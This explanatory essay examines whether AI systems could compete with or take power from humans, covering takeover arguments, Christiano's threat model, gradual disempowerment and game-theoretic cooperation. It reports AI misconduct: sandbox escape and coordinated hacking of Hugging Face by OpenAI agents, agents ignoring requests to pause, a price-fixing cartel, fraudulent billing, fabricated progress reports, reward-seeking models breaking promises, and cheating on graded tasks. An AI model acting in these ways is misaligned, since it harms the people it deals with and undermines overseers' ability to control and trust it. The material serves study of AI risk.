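# AI Systems as Competitors to Humans: Resources, Status and the Balance of Power

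## What power, competition and control mean here

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems write software, answer customers and buy and sell goods for the people who deploy them. As they become more capable, they may also compete with humans for jobs, land, electricity, influence over governments and the esteem that people now give one another. The balance of power here means how the ability to shape events is divided among humans, human institutions and AI systems. Economists, political scientists and researchers in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, disagree about how such competition would affect that balance. Some expect AI systems to end up with most of the power. Others think it would go to the people and firms that own the systems. Still others think markets and law would leave most humans richer and still in charge.

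People disagree partly because they use the same words to mean different things. Someone who warns that humans will "lose control" may mean that an engineer cannot switch a program off, or that voters can no longer change what their government does. Evidence about one does little to settle the other.

### Power and its forms

Power is the ability to get the outcomes one wants, including when others want something else. It can exist without being used, so a bank that could refuse a loan has power over the borrower even if it grants the loan.

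Economic power is control over money, goods and work; an employer has it if it can close the only factory in a town. Political power is the ability to make decisions that others accept as binding, as a parliament does when it raises a tax. Military power is the ability to use or threaten force, as a navy does when it blockades a port. Informational power is influence over what people know and how they interpret it. The company behind a search engine has much of this power because its ranking largely determines which of two accounts most readers see. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, use a similar list but split informational power into control over what counts as fact and influence over the story people tell about the facts. They think AI is most visibly powerful in these two areas today. They add that control of information adds to the other forms of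 power, since it guides both the targeting of weapons and the choice of evidence in policy.

The same article counts some AI systems as a fourth centre of power, beside people, the state and enterprises. It treats a system as an actor if others must plan around it, treat its outputs as decisions and find it hard to bypass. Fraud-detection software that freezes a customer's account meets this test. The test seems too generous, because if the bank's managers can easily replace the software, the bank still holds the power over the account. The case is harder if the bank has rebuilt its procedures around the software and cannot remove it without great disruption. The managers have then lost some power without anyone else gaining it, since the software wants nothing and so has not gained power in the ordinary sense.

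### Competition, conflict and status

Competition is rivalry for something that the rivals cannot all have in full, such as a lease that two shops both want. Arora-Jonsson, Brunsson and Hasse argue in *A New Understanding of Competition* that competition exists only where four elements occur together: actors, relationships between them, desire and scarcity. For AI, the doubtful element is desire. A chess program can beat every human alive without wanting anything that humans have. But an AI system can still take part in a competition by acting on someone else's desire. A pricing program that wins customers for its owner takes them from rival shops, whether or not the program itself wants anything.

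Conflict differs from competition in that the parties harm each other or threaten to. A shop that cuts its prices may leave a rival poorer, but it gains by attracting customers, while a shop that pays someone to break the rival's windows gains only through the damage. Conflict also tends to destroy part of what the parties want, so even bitter competitors have a reason to avoid it.

The line between competition and conflict can be thin in practice. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI systems in business, built a simulation in which several AI agents each manage a vending machine at the same location. (An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, with or without a human approving each one.) The agents get into price wars, which are ordinary competition. But Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize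 Profits* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, also deliberately sent its competitors to expensive suppliers, a mild form of conflict. It also formed a price-fixing cartel with them, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. So cooperation between AI systems is not necessarily good for the humans who deal with them.

Competition also depends on what the parties are competing for. Resources such as energy, money and computing hardware are useful regardless of what others have, and the supply of many of them can grow, so everyone can have more. Status is a position in a ranking by esteem or deference. People value it partly because others rank lower, and growth cannot move everyone up the ranking.

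Some resources behave rather like status. When people compete for goods in fixed supply, such as land, their share of total wealth matters more than the amount they own. Suppose humans own half of an economy worth 200 units, and later a tenth of one worth 3,000. Their holdings have tripled, from 100 to 300, so they can buy three times as much of anything whose price has not changed. But at an auction for a fixed stock of land, they once faced bidders with as much money as they had, and now face bidders with nine times as much.

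### What AI agents can do in late 2026

AI agents are improving fast at tasks with checkable answers, such as coding. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the same tasks take human testers. Its original plot showed this length doubling every four months, and an update on 20 November 2026 found some capabilities still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, who wrote the update, add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Earlier that month METR had concluded that AI development at Anthropic was going roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of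 AI models, although Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) noted. Models are weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reported. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that agents manage much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks imply.

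Running a company is a different kind of test, because a company has to obtain resources from people who are free to refuse. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes how the founders of Andon Labs took a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop in 2026, at $7,500 a month, and gave an AI agent named Luna $100,000 and human employees to manage. After about four months the shop was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Rent would explain about $30,000 of that, and Luna's management some of the rest. Luna approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop without staff and forced it to close.

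*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a newer trial with no human staff. On 30 November 2026, three leading models each launched five online businesses, with $1,000 and a bank account for each business, and ran them for 77 hours. All fifteen lost money. The results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* add up to twelve sales and about $2,700 in losses, and the model with the smallest average loss, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, sold nothing. The trial is weak evidence of how such companies would do over a year, because it was so short and its rules barred cold outreach to customers. Agents seem to do better at a settled routine. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that he doubts humans could do much better than the agent that has run a vending machine at Anthropic's office for about a year.

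None of these businesses is a serious competitor yet, but it is easy to imagine one that would be. It would have human shareholders and AI agents in nearly every job from purchasing to chief executive, and it would make a profit and keep growing.

### Three ways an AI-run company could take power from humans

The agents might pursue their own goals by diverting revenue into computing capacity for more copies of themselves, disguising the payments in the accounts, and working around the shareholders who try to stop them. This would be a failure of alignment, the degree to which an AI system's goals match what humans want, and the shareholders would lose along with everyone else.

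*7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), by the company Bottleneck Labs, describes an experiment that comes some way towards this. The company gave seven models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible. One of them, Qwen 3.8, billed strangers a total of $12,431 for work it had not done. Nobody had asked for fraud, but the model was pursuing a goal the experimenters had set, which is some distance from having ambitions of its own. The agents also don't seem to have sought resources single-mindedly, since almost every one chose to sleep for most of the trial, one of them for more than 40 hours at a stretch.

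Now suppose that the agents obey perfectly, and the majority shareholder tells them to buy every warehouse in the region, squeeze the suppliers and pay for the campaigns of friendly politicians. The shareholder gains the power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates harmful human use from misalignment because harmful use can begin with a system "working exactly as intended". Closer alignment with the owner makes matters worse for everyone else, because the agents carry out the owner's plans more effectively. The price-fixing vending machine is obedient if its owner wanted profit at any cost and is pleased with the $3 water, and misaligned if the owner is appalled. The test is whether it stops when the owner finds out and objects.

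The company could also push people aside without anyone intending it or any agent seeking power. Its agents work around the clock for less than a salary, so it charges less. Customers switch because they want cheaper parcels, and competitors either dismiss their own staff or close. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) builds its case on this process. It argues that firms that insist on close human oversight lose ground to firms that hand decisions over, so even managers who dislike where this leads feel pressure to do the same. In a blog post quoted by Observer, Andon Labs' founders gave a similar reason for opening their shop: "we believe this future is coming regardless".

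Market displacement leaves people with no one to bargain with or punish. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues describe a market as a coordination mechanism, not an actor, so nobody can hold it responsible for a decision. It is also less clear who gains the power that people lose. Formally, it goes to the owners, who collect the profits, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that much of it could in effect pass to the AI systems, because AI labour would be too fast, too large in scale and too complex for humans to oversee. The question is whether people who receive the income from a business they no longer understand can still direct it.

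At a single company, market pressure could put the agents in charge, an owner could then exploit them, and the agents could later drift from the owner's aims. But evidence for one of these developments is not necessarily evidence for another. An experiment in which a model deceives its operator does not show that markets will push humans aside, and falling wages do not show that any AI system has hostile goals.

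### Control by whom, over what

Human control is humans' ability to direct, correct or stop AI systems and the institutions that use them. The term is ambiguous unless one specifies which humans have this ability.

Control in the narrowest sense is an operator's ability to direct and stop a system. *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes how Evan Ratliff joked about a company outing to the agents at his start-up, HurumoAI. They exchanged more than 150 messages about venues and dates, and used up $30 of computing credit, before he shut them down. Directing them was harder than stopping them because, by his estimate, they made up a tenth of what they told him, including a detailed report of a 40% gain in mobile performance when no development work had taken place. Unreliable reports also make it harder for an operator to know when to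 stop a system.

In a wider sense of the word, citizens have control over institutions. Kulveit and colleagues divide this into explicit control, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and implicit control, which comes from economies and states needing people's work and thought to function. The widest sense is humanity's control over its own future. Sienicki and Sienicki define its permanent loss as the point where humanity has no meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and no realistic way to regain it, which could happen while people remain alive and prosperous.

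Operators can keep full control of their AI systems while citizens lose control over their own lives. Imagine a country where nearly every firm has become an AI-run company that obeys its operators and halts within a second of being told to. Strikes and boycotts have little effect, because the firms employ hardly anyone and residents without wages spend too little to affect a firm much. The government's revenue now comes largely from taxes on company profits instead of people's work, so ministers have good reason to listen to a few hundred large shareholders. Elections still take place and no machine has disobeyed anyone, but most people have much less say over how they live. This is why Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not sufficient.

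The example shows only that this outcome is possible. It assumes that AI replaces nearly all human work, which would be a sharp break from the past. By Kulveit and colleagues' own figures, the labour share, the part of national income paid for human work, has stayed near 60% in the United States for over a century. The example also assumes that votes lose their influence once voters have little economic power. The outcome might be quite different in a country with strong courts, or one where most households own shares in the companies.

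If a company's AI agents escape their operators' control, citizens' institutions may still be able to make up for the loss, for example by having a court freeze the company's bank account. But control within each country doesn't guarantee control by humanity as a whole. Every electorate might control its own government and still vote to hand more and more decisions to AI systems because it fears other countries.

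The danger from AI systems with goals of their own depends on whether greater capability is enough to put a party in charge, whether those goals would bring the systems into competition with humans, and when that competition would turn violent. The danger from AI's owners and from markets depends on how much work, land, energy and status humans would lose, whether trade would still leave them well off, whether governments would keep serving people they no longer need, and how widely ownership of AI would spread. These questions are still open, and the answers affect which safeguards are worth adopting and which humans those safeguards would keep in control.

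## The argument that a more capable species takes control

Humans decide what happens to gorillas. They choose which forests to clear and which to protect, and gorillas cannot understand these decisions, let alone contest them. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the term "gorilla problem" for the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that contains machines far more intelligent than they are.

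Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, turned the comparison into an argument in 2020. In the passage that AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* quotes, he expects AI systems to become better than humans at the tasks by which humans maintain control. If the systems don't want to obey, he writes, humanity might become "only Earth's second most powerful 'species'". In steps, the argument is:

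1. Humans control the Earth because of their cognitive abilities.
2. AI systems will come to exceed those abilities.
3. These systems will have goals of their own.
4. They will not reliably defer to humans.
5. So humans could lose control of their future.

AI Impacts, a research group, also gives a shorter version that goes straight from superior ability to the conclusion that humans will lose control and the future will lose most of its value. This version is much harder to defend because it skips the premises about goals and obedience. A system that outperforms every human and does whatever its operators ask may give them a great deal of power without taking any from them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith often uses the argument when he has only two sentences to explain the risk, but he calls it "very far from airtight logic".

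### Whether intelligence put humans in charge

Greater intelligence does not generally bring dominance. AI Impacts points out that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but do not clearly dominate them, and that a calculator is better than everyone at arithmetic but does not control anyone. Ngo's wording largely avoids the calculator objection because he refers to the particular tasks humans use to maintain control. Those presumably include planning, persuading, inventing and fighting, of which arithmetic is a small part.

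A more serious objection is that humans owe their position to culture and large-scale cooperation. People have had brains of about the modern size for well over 100,000 years, but for most of that time they were fairly rare. Their position changed as they became able to learn more from one another and work together in larger numbers. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people had long made a living. The explorers were presumably no less intelligent than the Yandruwandha, but they lacked knowledge that the Yandruwandha had built up over generations, such as how to prepare a local fern called nardoo so that it was safe to live on. A machine that is merely cleverer than any one person might also lack the knowledge it needed, and it would face eight billion people with libraries, armies and courts.

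The usual reply is that AI systems would be very good at accumulating knowledge and working together. A surgeon takes more than a decade to train, and the next surgeon has to start from the beginning. A developer with one capable model can run thousands of copies as soon as it has the hardware, and can improve them all with a single update. Developers also train the models on human writing, so the models start with much of human culture, which gorillas could never draw on.

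Coordination is the doubtful part of this reply. Copies of a model work for different customers under different instructions, so they need not have the same aim despite their shared design. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales notes that whether AI systems would join forces depends partly on whether humans have something to offer as allies and whether the systems can cooperate better with one another than with people. The vending-machine cartel suggests that AI agents can cooperate when it is profitable, but conspiring against a government is much harder than fixing the price of water.

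Humans dominate because they can learn, store what they learn and act together in large numbers, so the premise needs to include more than individual intelligence. AI systems may well acquire the other abilities, but a high score on a test of individual skill is weak evidence that they have.

### Whether AI systems will surpass humans and want something else

The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a quantity of power that can be extrapolated from animals through humans to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that the argument requires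 only that this trend continue past the human level. He adds that mental abilities correlate in people, in other animals and across generations of AI models, so the models that translate best also tend to forecast politics best. Early models failed to add one trophy to two, but an internal OpenAI model has since solved Navier-Stokes, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow.

Alexander seems to be right about the trend, but Pinker's point about experiments matters more for power than for mathematics. A mathematician can check a proof at a desk, while someone planning a coup needs to know which officers will stay loyal and can't learn that by thought alone. Superhuman reasoning would still help a great deal with using the available facts.

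AI systems are also improving quickly at practical work. Paul Christiano, who helped to invent the technique behind modern chatbots and now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, cites a benchmark of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours. According to his figures, reported in Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), AI systems did under 2% of the jobs acceptably a year ago and do about 40% now. At that pace they may soon be able to do the remaining 60%, although progress on the hardest jobs could be slower.

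A system's abilities do not determine its goals. Bales sets out the usual argument for expecting AI systems to seek power. Developers may build systems that pursue goals because they are useful, or training may produce such systems unintentionally. Money, technology and influence help with almost any goal, and having more of them usually helps more. So systems with very different goals could all have a reason to seek power.

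Bales guesses that AI "won't insatiably seek power", both because he doubts parts of the argument and because he expects people to act against the risk. His doubts are most convincing for goals that a system can fully achieve. An AI system that keeps a warehouse at 18 degrees gains almost nothing from owning a second warehouse. It might still want more power to stop anyone from interfering with the thermostat, but each further bit of certainty is worth less than the last, and a grab for power is likely to provoke interference. Still, even a system with a far from insatiable desire for power could want more than humans would willingly give it.

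The comparison with gorillas is weakest on whether the more capable species would defer to the less capable one. Gorillas did not design humans, choose their values or test them before releasing them, whereas developers try to do all of this with AI systems. Capable agents also sometimes defer to less capable ones, as when generals obey politicians who know little about war. But the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton says that nature offers few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one, and he compares human oversight of superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult" (reported in Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

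The comparison with animal species is weak here because no animal has ever built another. The comparison with generals is better, but only partly reassuring. Generals obey partly because they grew up in a society that expects it and partly because other officers would refuse to join a coup. It is unclear whether training gives AI systems anything equivalent. Bales mentions some reasons for hope, such as the possibility that training might give a model firm rules against harming people, but there is still no general solution to the problem of giving a system the goals its makers intend.

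Even with an off switch, humans would still need AI systems to defer to them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom AI Impacts also quotes, observes that chimpanzees had every reason to switch humanity off but never managed it, because humans anticipate threats and plan around them. A more intelligent machine could do this better than humans. But it would only do so if it already objected to being switched off, which is why much depends on getting its goals right beforehand.

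### From ability to power

Even if AI systems surpass humans, have different goals and refuse to defer to them, they would not necessarily win. There are historical cases on both sides.

Gorillas lost most of their range because people wanted farmland, timber and meat, not because anyone set out to conquer them. Mountain gorillas have since recovered to a little over 1,000 because people decided to protect them. In both periods the outcome depended on what humans wanted. But gorillas cannot make weapons or treaties, and they have never had anything that humans needed and could not simply take. In a contest with AI systems, humans would start out controlling the power stations, chip factories and armies. The gorilla case is a good illustration of life after one side has won completely, but it is little help in predicting how the contest would go.

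People keep partial control over corporations and states, which suggests that the same may be possible for other very capable entities. No individual could design and build an airliner or stop the French state by force, yet shareholders dismiss chief executives, courts fine companies and voters remove governments. This is partly because these organisations consist of people, who can leak information, strike or refuse an order. A company with AI agents in nearly every job would lose most of that restraint, leaving mainly external restraints such as courts and customers.

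Outside restraints on a powerful organisation can also fail to serve the people under its power. By the early nineteenth century Britain's East India Company ruled much of India with a private army of around 200,000 men. Parliament gradually took more control of the company, and the Crown took over its territories in 1858. The people who controlled the company were in London, and the Indians under its rule had very little say before or after the Crown took over.

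The Spanish conquests in the Americas are more worrying, because the winners were few and had no advantage in intelligence. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. The Mexica, who ruled the Aztec empire, drove him out of their capital in 1520 and killed hundreds of his men. He took the city the next year with roughly 1,000 Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies, many from Tlaxcala, a state that had fought the Mexica for decades. Smallpox had already killed many of the defenders, including their ruler. In Peru, Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men, at the end of a civil war.

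Steel, horses and disease all helped Cortés conquer the Aztecs, but he would probably have failed if the Tlaxcalans had refused to shelter him after an earlier defeat. They had sensible reasons for siding with him against the Aztecs, their old enemy. The Spanish Crown granted them privileges, but they lost their independence. Likewise, an AI system might not need to be stronger than humanity to take control if some humans saw it as useful against others.

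These conquests make a takeover by a small or initially weak party more plausible, but they give no reason to think that such attempts usually work. People remember the expeditions that succeeded. About 300 Spaniards marched into Florida under Pánfilo de Narváez in 1528, and four survived. The Mapuche in southern Chile held off Spanish rule for centuries. Cortés could also call on ships and men from Spanish colonies that the Mexica couldn't reach, whereas AI systems would start out on hardware that their opponents own.

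### Christiano's account of the advantages AI would have

In the Hinton Lectures, which he gave in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026, Christiano argued that AI systems might take over. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing goals control what happens on Earth, as humans do today. In the transcript of his conversation with Wiblin, he adds that a president who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

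He said that if progress continues as it has since 2018, billions of AI systems could be running in four years, each better than the most skilled people at every task, much faster at thinking and relentless in pursuing its goals (BetaKit, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026). He thinks such systems would have the advantage over humans in hacking, politics, persuasion, using drones and robots, and developing new weapons.

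He also expects them to exploit human divisions, much as Cortés did. A system working against a government could recruit human allies and, as he says in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), "play off humans with conflicting goals". If the government then tried to shut AI down, ordinary people might not be able to tell whether the AI, the government or a technology company was to blame. Whoever shut it down first would also be at a disadvantage, because rivals could go on using it.

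Much of this is plausible, but it depends heavily on the forecast of billions of superhuman systems. Fewer or slower systems would have a smaller advantage, and people would have more time to notice them. Even systems with a large advantage would still have physical needs. If they defeated the people who run the power stations, for example, they would have to run the stations themselves.

Christiano's probability estimates differ because they rest on different assumptions. In September, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over one year and 15% over three, all things considered. In the lectures he called the risk within three years "high" and declined to give a single number, but said it would be something like a coin flip if the industry built AI as quickly and easily as it could, which he doesn't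 expect. A few days later, in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he said the risk over the next year was more like 10% than 1%. He also gave about a one in three chance that superintelligence arrives within a year if development does not slow. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, those last two answers imply at least a 30% chance that humans would lose control of it if it arrived.

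His one-year figure therefore more than doubled in about two months. He attributes his faster timelines to AI's recent results in mathematics and computer science, and to evidence from Anthropic and METR that AI progress there has roughly doubled in pace. These are reasons to expect capable systems sooner, but they have little to do with whether such systems would try to take over or would succeed. A reader who doubts those steps could accept all the new evidence and still reach a low estimate.

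Reasonable people could reach very different estimates of the chance that AI systems take control. Suppose someone puts the chance that AI systems surpass humans at 90%, the chance that they then have goals of their own at 60%, the chance that they then refuse to defer at 50%, and the chance that they then overpower humans at 40%. Multiplying these gives about 11%. Raising the last three to 80%, 70% and 70% gives about 35%. None of these inputs comes from data, and Christiano says that his own figures are subjective and not based on a model.

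In 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents took control of the system evaluating them. Paul Christiano thinks a similar incident with much more capable models could be hard to recover from. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who largely shares Christiano's worries, says he thinks many people doubt this step in the argument. He agrees that such an incident could snowball, but lists ways it might not. The agents might stop once they had their reward, or decide that going further was too risky, or people might notice while they could still reverse the damage.

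Other researchers' views vary widely. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, while the AI researcher Gary Marcus sees no credible near-term scenario for human extinction, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*. Humans could lose control to AI without going extinct, so Marcus's view doesn't rule out a takeover.

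### Why a capable AI might prefer to cooperate

Strong animals often leave weaker ones alone because the weaker ones are useful to them. Large reef fish let the small cleaner wrasse swim in and out of their mouths because having their parasites removed every week benefits them more than one small meal would.

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod studied the same logic with a computer tournament. He invited researchers to submit programs that would play a simple game against each other many times. In each round, both players earned 3 points if they both cooperated and 1 point if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player earned nothing and the other earned 5. Tit for tat, one of the simplest entries, won. It cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. It also spread when Axelrod let successful programs multiply from one generation to the next.

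Suppose there is always a 90% chance of another round, so that a game lasts ten rounds on average. Steady cooperation then scores an average of 3 × 10 = 30 points, while exploiting a partner who never cooperates again scores 5 + (1 × 9) = 14. A player's intelligence does not change these totals, and a more intelligent player should be quicker to see that cooperation scores higher.

But the result depends on the partner's ability to retaliate. An AI system that could permanently overpower humans might then earn, say, 4 points a round because it would no longer have to share. A takeover would be worth 5 + (4 × 9) = 41 points, more than the 30 from cooperating. If the attempt might fail and leave the system with 14 points, it would be worthwhile only when the chance of success was above about 59%. If humans contributed so much to the economy that ruling without their help would yield just 2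 points a round, a takeover would be worth 23 points, and the system should cooperate even if it were certain to win.

The case for cooperation is therefore strong while humans are useful or can fight back, and it weakens as they become less useful and less able to fight. It also depends on the two sides wanting things they can share. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued that two species will come into conflict if both want to be the dominant one, because only one can be. Most goals do not exclude each other in this way. For example, an AI system that wanted computing power could buy it.

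Other AI systems could also help keep the peace. Bales suggests that if only some systems cared about human flourishing, those systems might build safeguards for people. A system planning a takeover would then face opponents as capable as itself, which would lower its chance of success.

However, cooperation would not necessarily leave humans in control. Bales distinguishes several things that people could lose: freedom from illegitimate power over them, the capacity to build a good life, and influence over the course of civilisation. He concludes that the most radical losses would require AI systems to become extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this is speculative. But on some accounts of power, one party dominates others if it can control them without regard to their interests, even if it never does. People who traded happily with AI systems that could overpower them would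 be prosperous and safe for as long as the systems found the trade worthwhile.

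## Whether AI systems would act as competitors

An AI system could be more capable than humans without competing with them. But training could give a system aims that its developers never intended. And among many AI systems, the ones that take more for themselves could become more common, even if they were very rare at first.

### Why open-ended goals call for more resources

Money and technology help with almost any goal, as Bales notes, but they matter most for a goal that a system can never fully achieve. A system that wanted to prove as many theorems as possible could always use more processors. The processors need electricity, the power stations need land, and humans have other uses for both. Mohseni (2026) uses this point in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* to argue that an AI system with open-ended goals will want the resources that humans have.

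Most tasks people give AI agents, such as booking a flight, are not open-ended, which is a good reason to doubt that today's agents have far-reaching goals.

However, even a limited task can lead an agent to seek many resources if it can't finish the task. An agent that has tried every key it owns on a safe could use more keys, a drill, and help from others with better tools. Unless something makes it give up, it may keep looking for tools for as long as it runs. OpenAI's agents did something like this in the summer of 2026.

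### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to leave one another messages, reached the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes these as dangerous actions "that no human directed". An unreleased research model, running with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products, carried out most of the activity. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the activity against Hugging Face.

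The agents organised themselves surprisingly well and divided up the work. One of them issued about a tenth of all assignments during the periods when it was active. Some stopped working on their own tasks to gain access and information that might help the group later. Others gave up their own chance of success. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes one that reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, told Gizmodo that AI was starting to look like "a second intelligent species", and that he would not have expected such altruism between agents a year earlier.

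The agents were only trying to pass the test, by cheating if necessary. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. Many agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating. But they had read that the grader, the program that scores their work, would also check how they found it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for days in search of something more convincing. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the extra effort did not help them.

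This supports the view that the agents were persistent at a set task and had no larger ambition. Several other details fit that view. The agents got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. Some read the message board, judged the activity unethical and left, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. When OpenAI later repeated this kind of test with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure sometimes fell more than a hundredfold. A settled desire for power would probably not disappear so easily, although a system hiding such a desire might behave the same way.

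The deflationary reading is probably right about motives, but it is not very comforting, because Hugging Face lost control of some of its servers regardless of what the agents wanted them for. The original task also did not reliably limit what the agents would do. One agent recognised that it should not run unauthorised code on a real company's system, and paused. Another then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and carried on. Agents that take goals from one another could end up pursuing goals very different from anything a human asked for, even if none of them was ambitious at the start.

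OpenAI had an interest in how the incident looked, so outside scrutiny matters. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, a short time for an incident with 70,000 messages. OpenAI concedes that its usual monitors were not running on these tests and estimates that they would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

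### Models that aim to please the grader

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds of behaviour that scored well more likely. A model can score well by learning to do what its developers want, or by learning to work out what the grader rewards and do that. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

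*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy was then given a coding task that it could finish only by using a certain tool, and had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

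During training, the model's honesty came to depend more on what it believed the grader rewarded. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%.

Højmark and colleagues also tested whether later versions simply absorb invented documents better. They set up conflicts over harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, and varied who was on each side. Between early and late training, the models moved towards the grader's preference when it conflicted with that of users, OpenAI's leaders or European law. Their behaviour changed comparatively little when the grader was not involved. The trend was clear in two of the four main coding tests and mixed in the other two.

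This may not carry over to other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish versions from before and after this type of training, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce it, or the effect may depend on details of how OpenAI trained o3.

A model that seeks a high score is an unusual competitor, because people don't have to give up resources for it to receive one. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* points out that such a model typically seeks only a high score for its current actions, so different copies generally share no goal, and that many of these models would settle for very little. But the same post warns that vastly superhuman systems of this kind would pose an enormous risk of loss of control. Højmark and colleagues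 note that, in the extreme, a model might try to take over the process that produces its reward. If it also sought to protect that process from interference, it would have a use for guards, spare computers and a reliable power supply.

There is some evidence that the habit is confined to tasks the model believes are graded. Researchers at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that this model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, cheated readily on graded tasks but otherwise behaved no worse than the ordinary model. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. But the researchers could get it to do both by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader visible.

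Developers are also getting better at discouraging cheating. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that the security start-up Gray Swan tested models across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time. Models from several other companies cheated at least 10% of the time. Even at 0.8%, a firm whose agents had a thousand such opportunities a day would see about eight cases of cheating.

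### Agents that have to earn their keep

Agents may also compete because their circumstances reward it. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) ran 24 small simulated worlds for 25 days each, with six identical agents in each world. Every agent started with 38 units of energy and lost 3 a day, plus a little each time it called its underlying model. In most of the worlds, an agent that reached zero was permanently removed. There were only three tasks a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units. The agents could talk, vote, compete for work and give one another energy, but nobody told them to trade or form alliances.

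The agents did both. In the 12 worlds of the main experiment, they made 86 transfers of energy, 30 of which kept an agent going when it was about to run out. Some of the transfers were loans. In worlds where the agents elected a leader to assign tasks, candidates began to offer work in return for votes. One candidate won on such a promise, gave the tasks to three other agents, and later confessed, "I made you a promise and I broke it". Inequality was higher in these worlds than in those where the elected leader had no say over the tasks, and the leaders who assigned tasks gave themselves more of the work.

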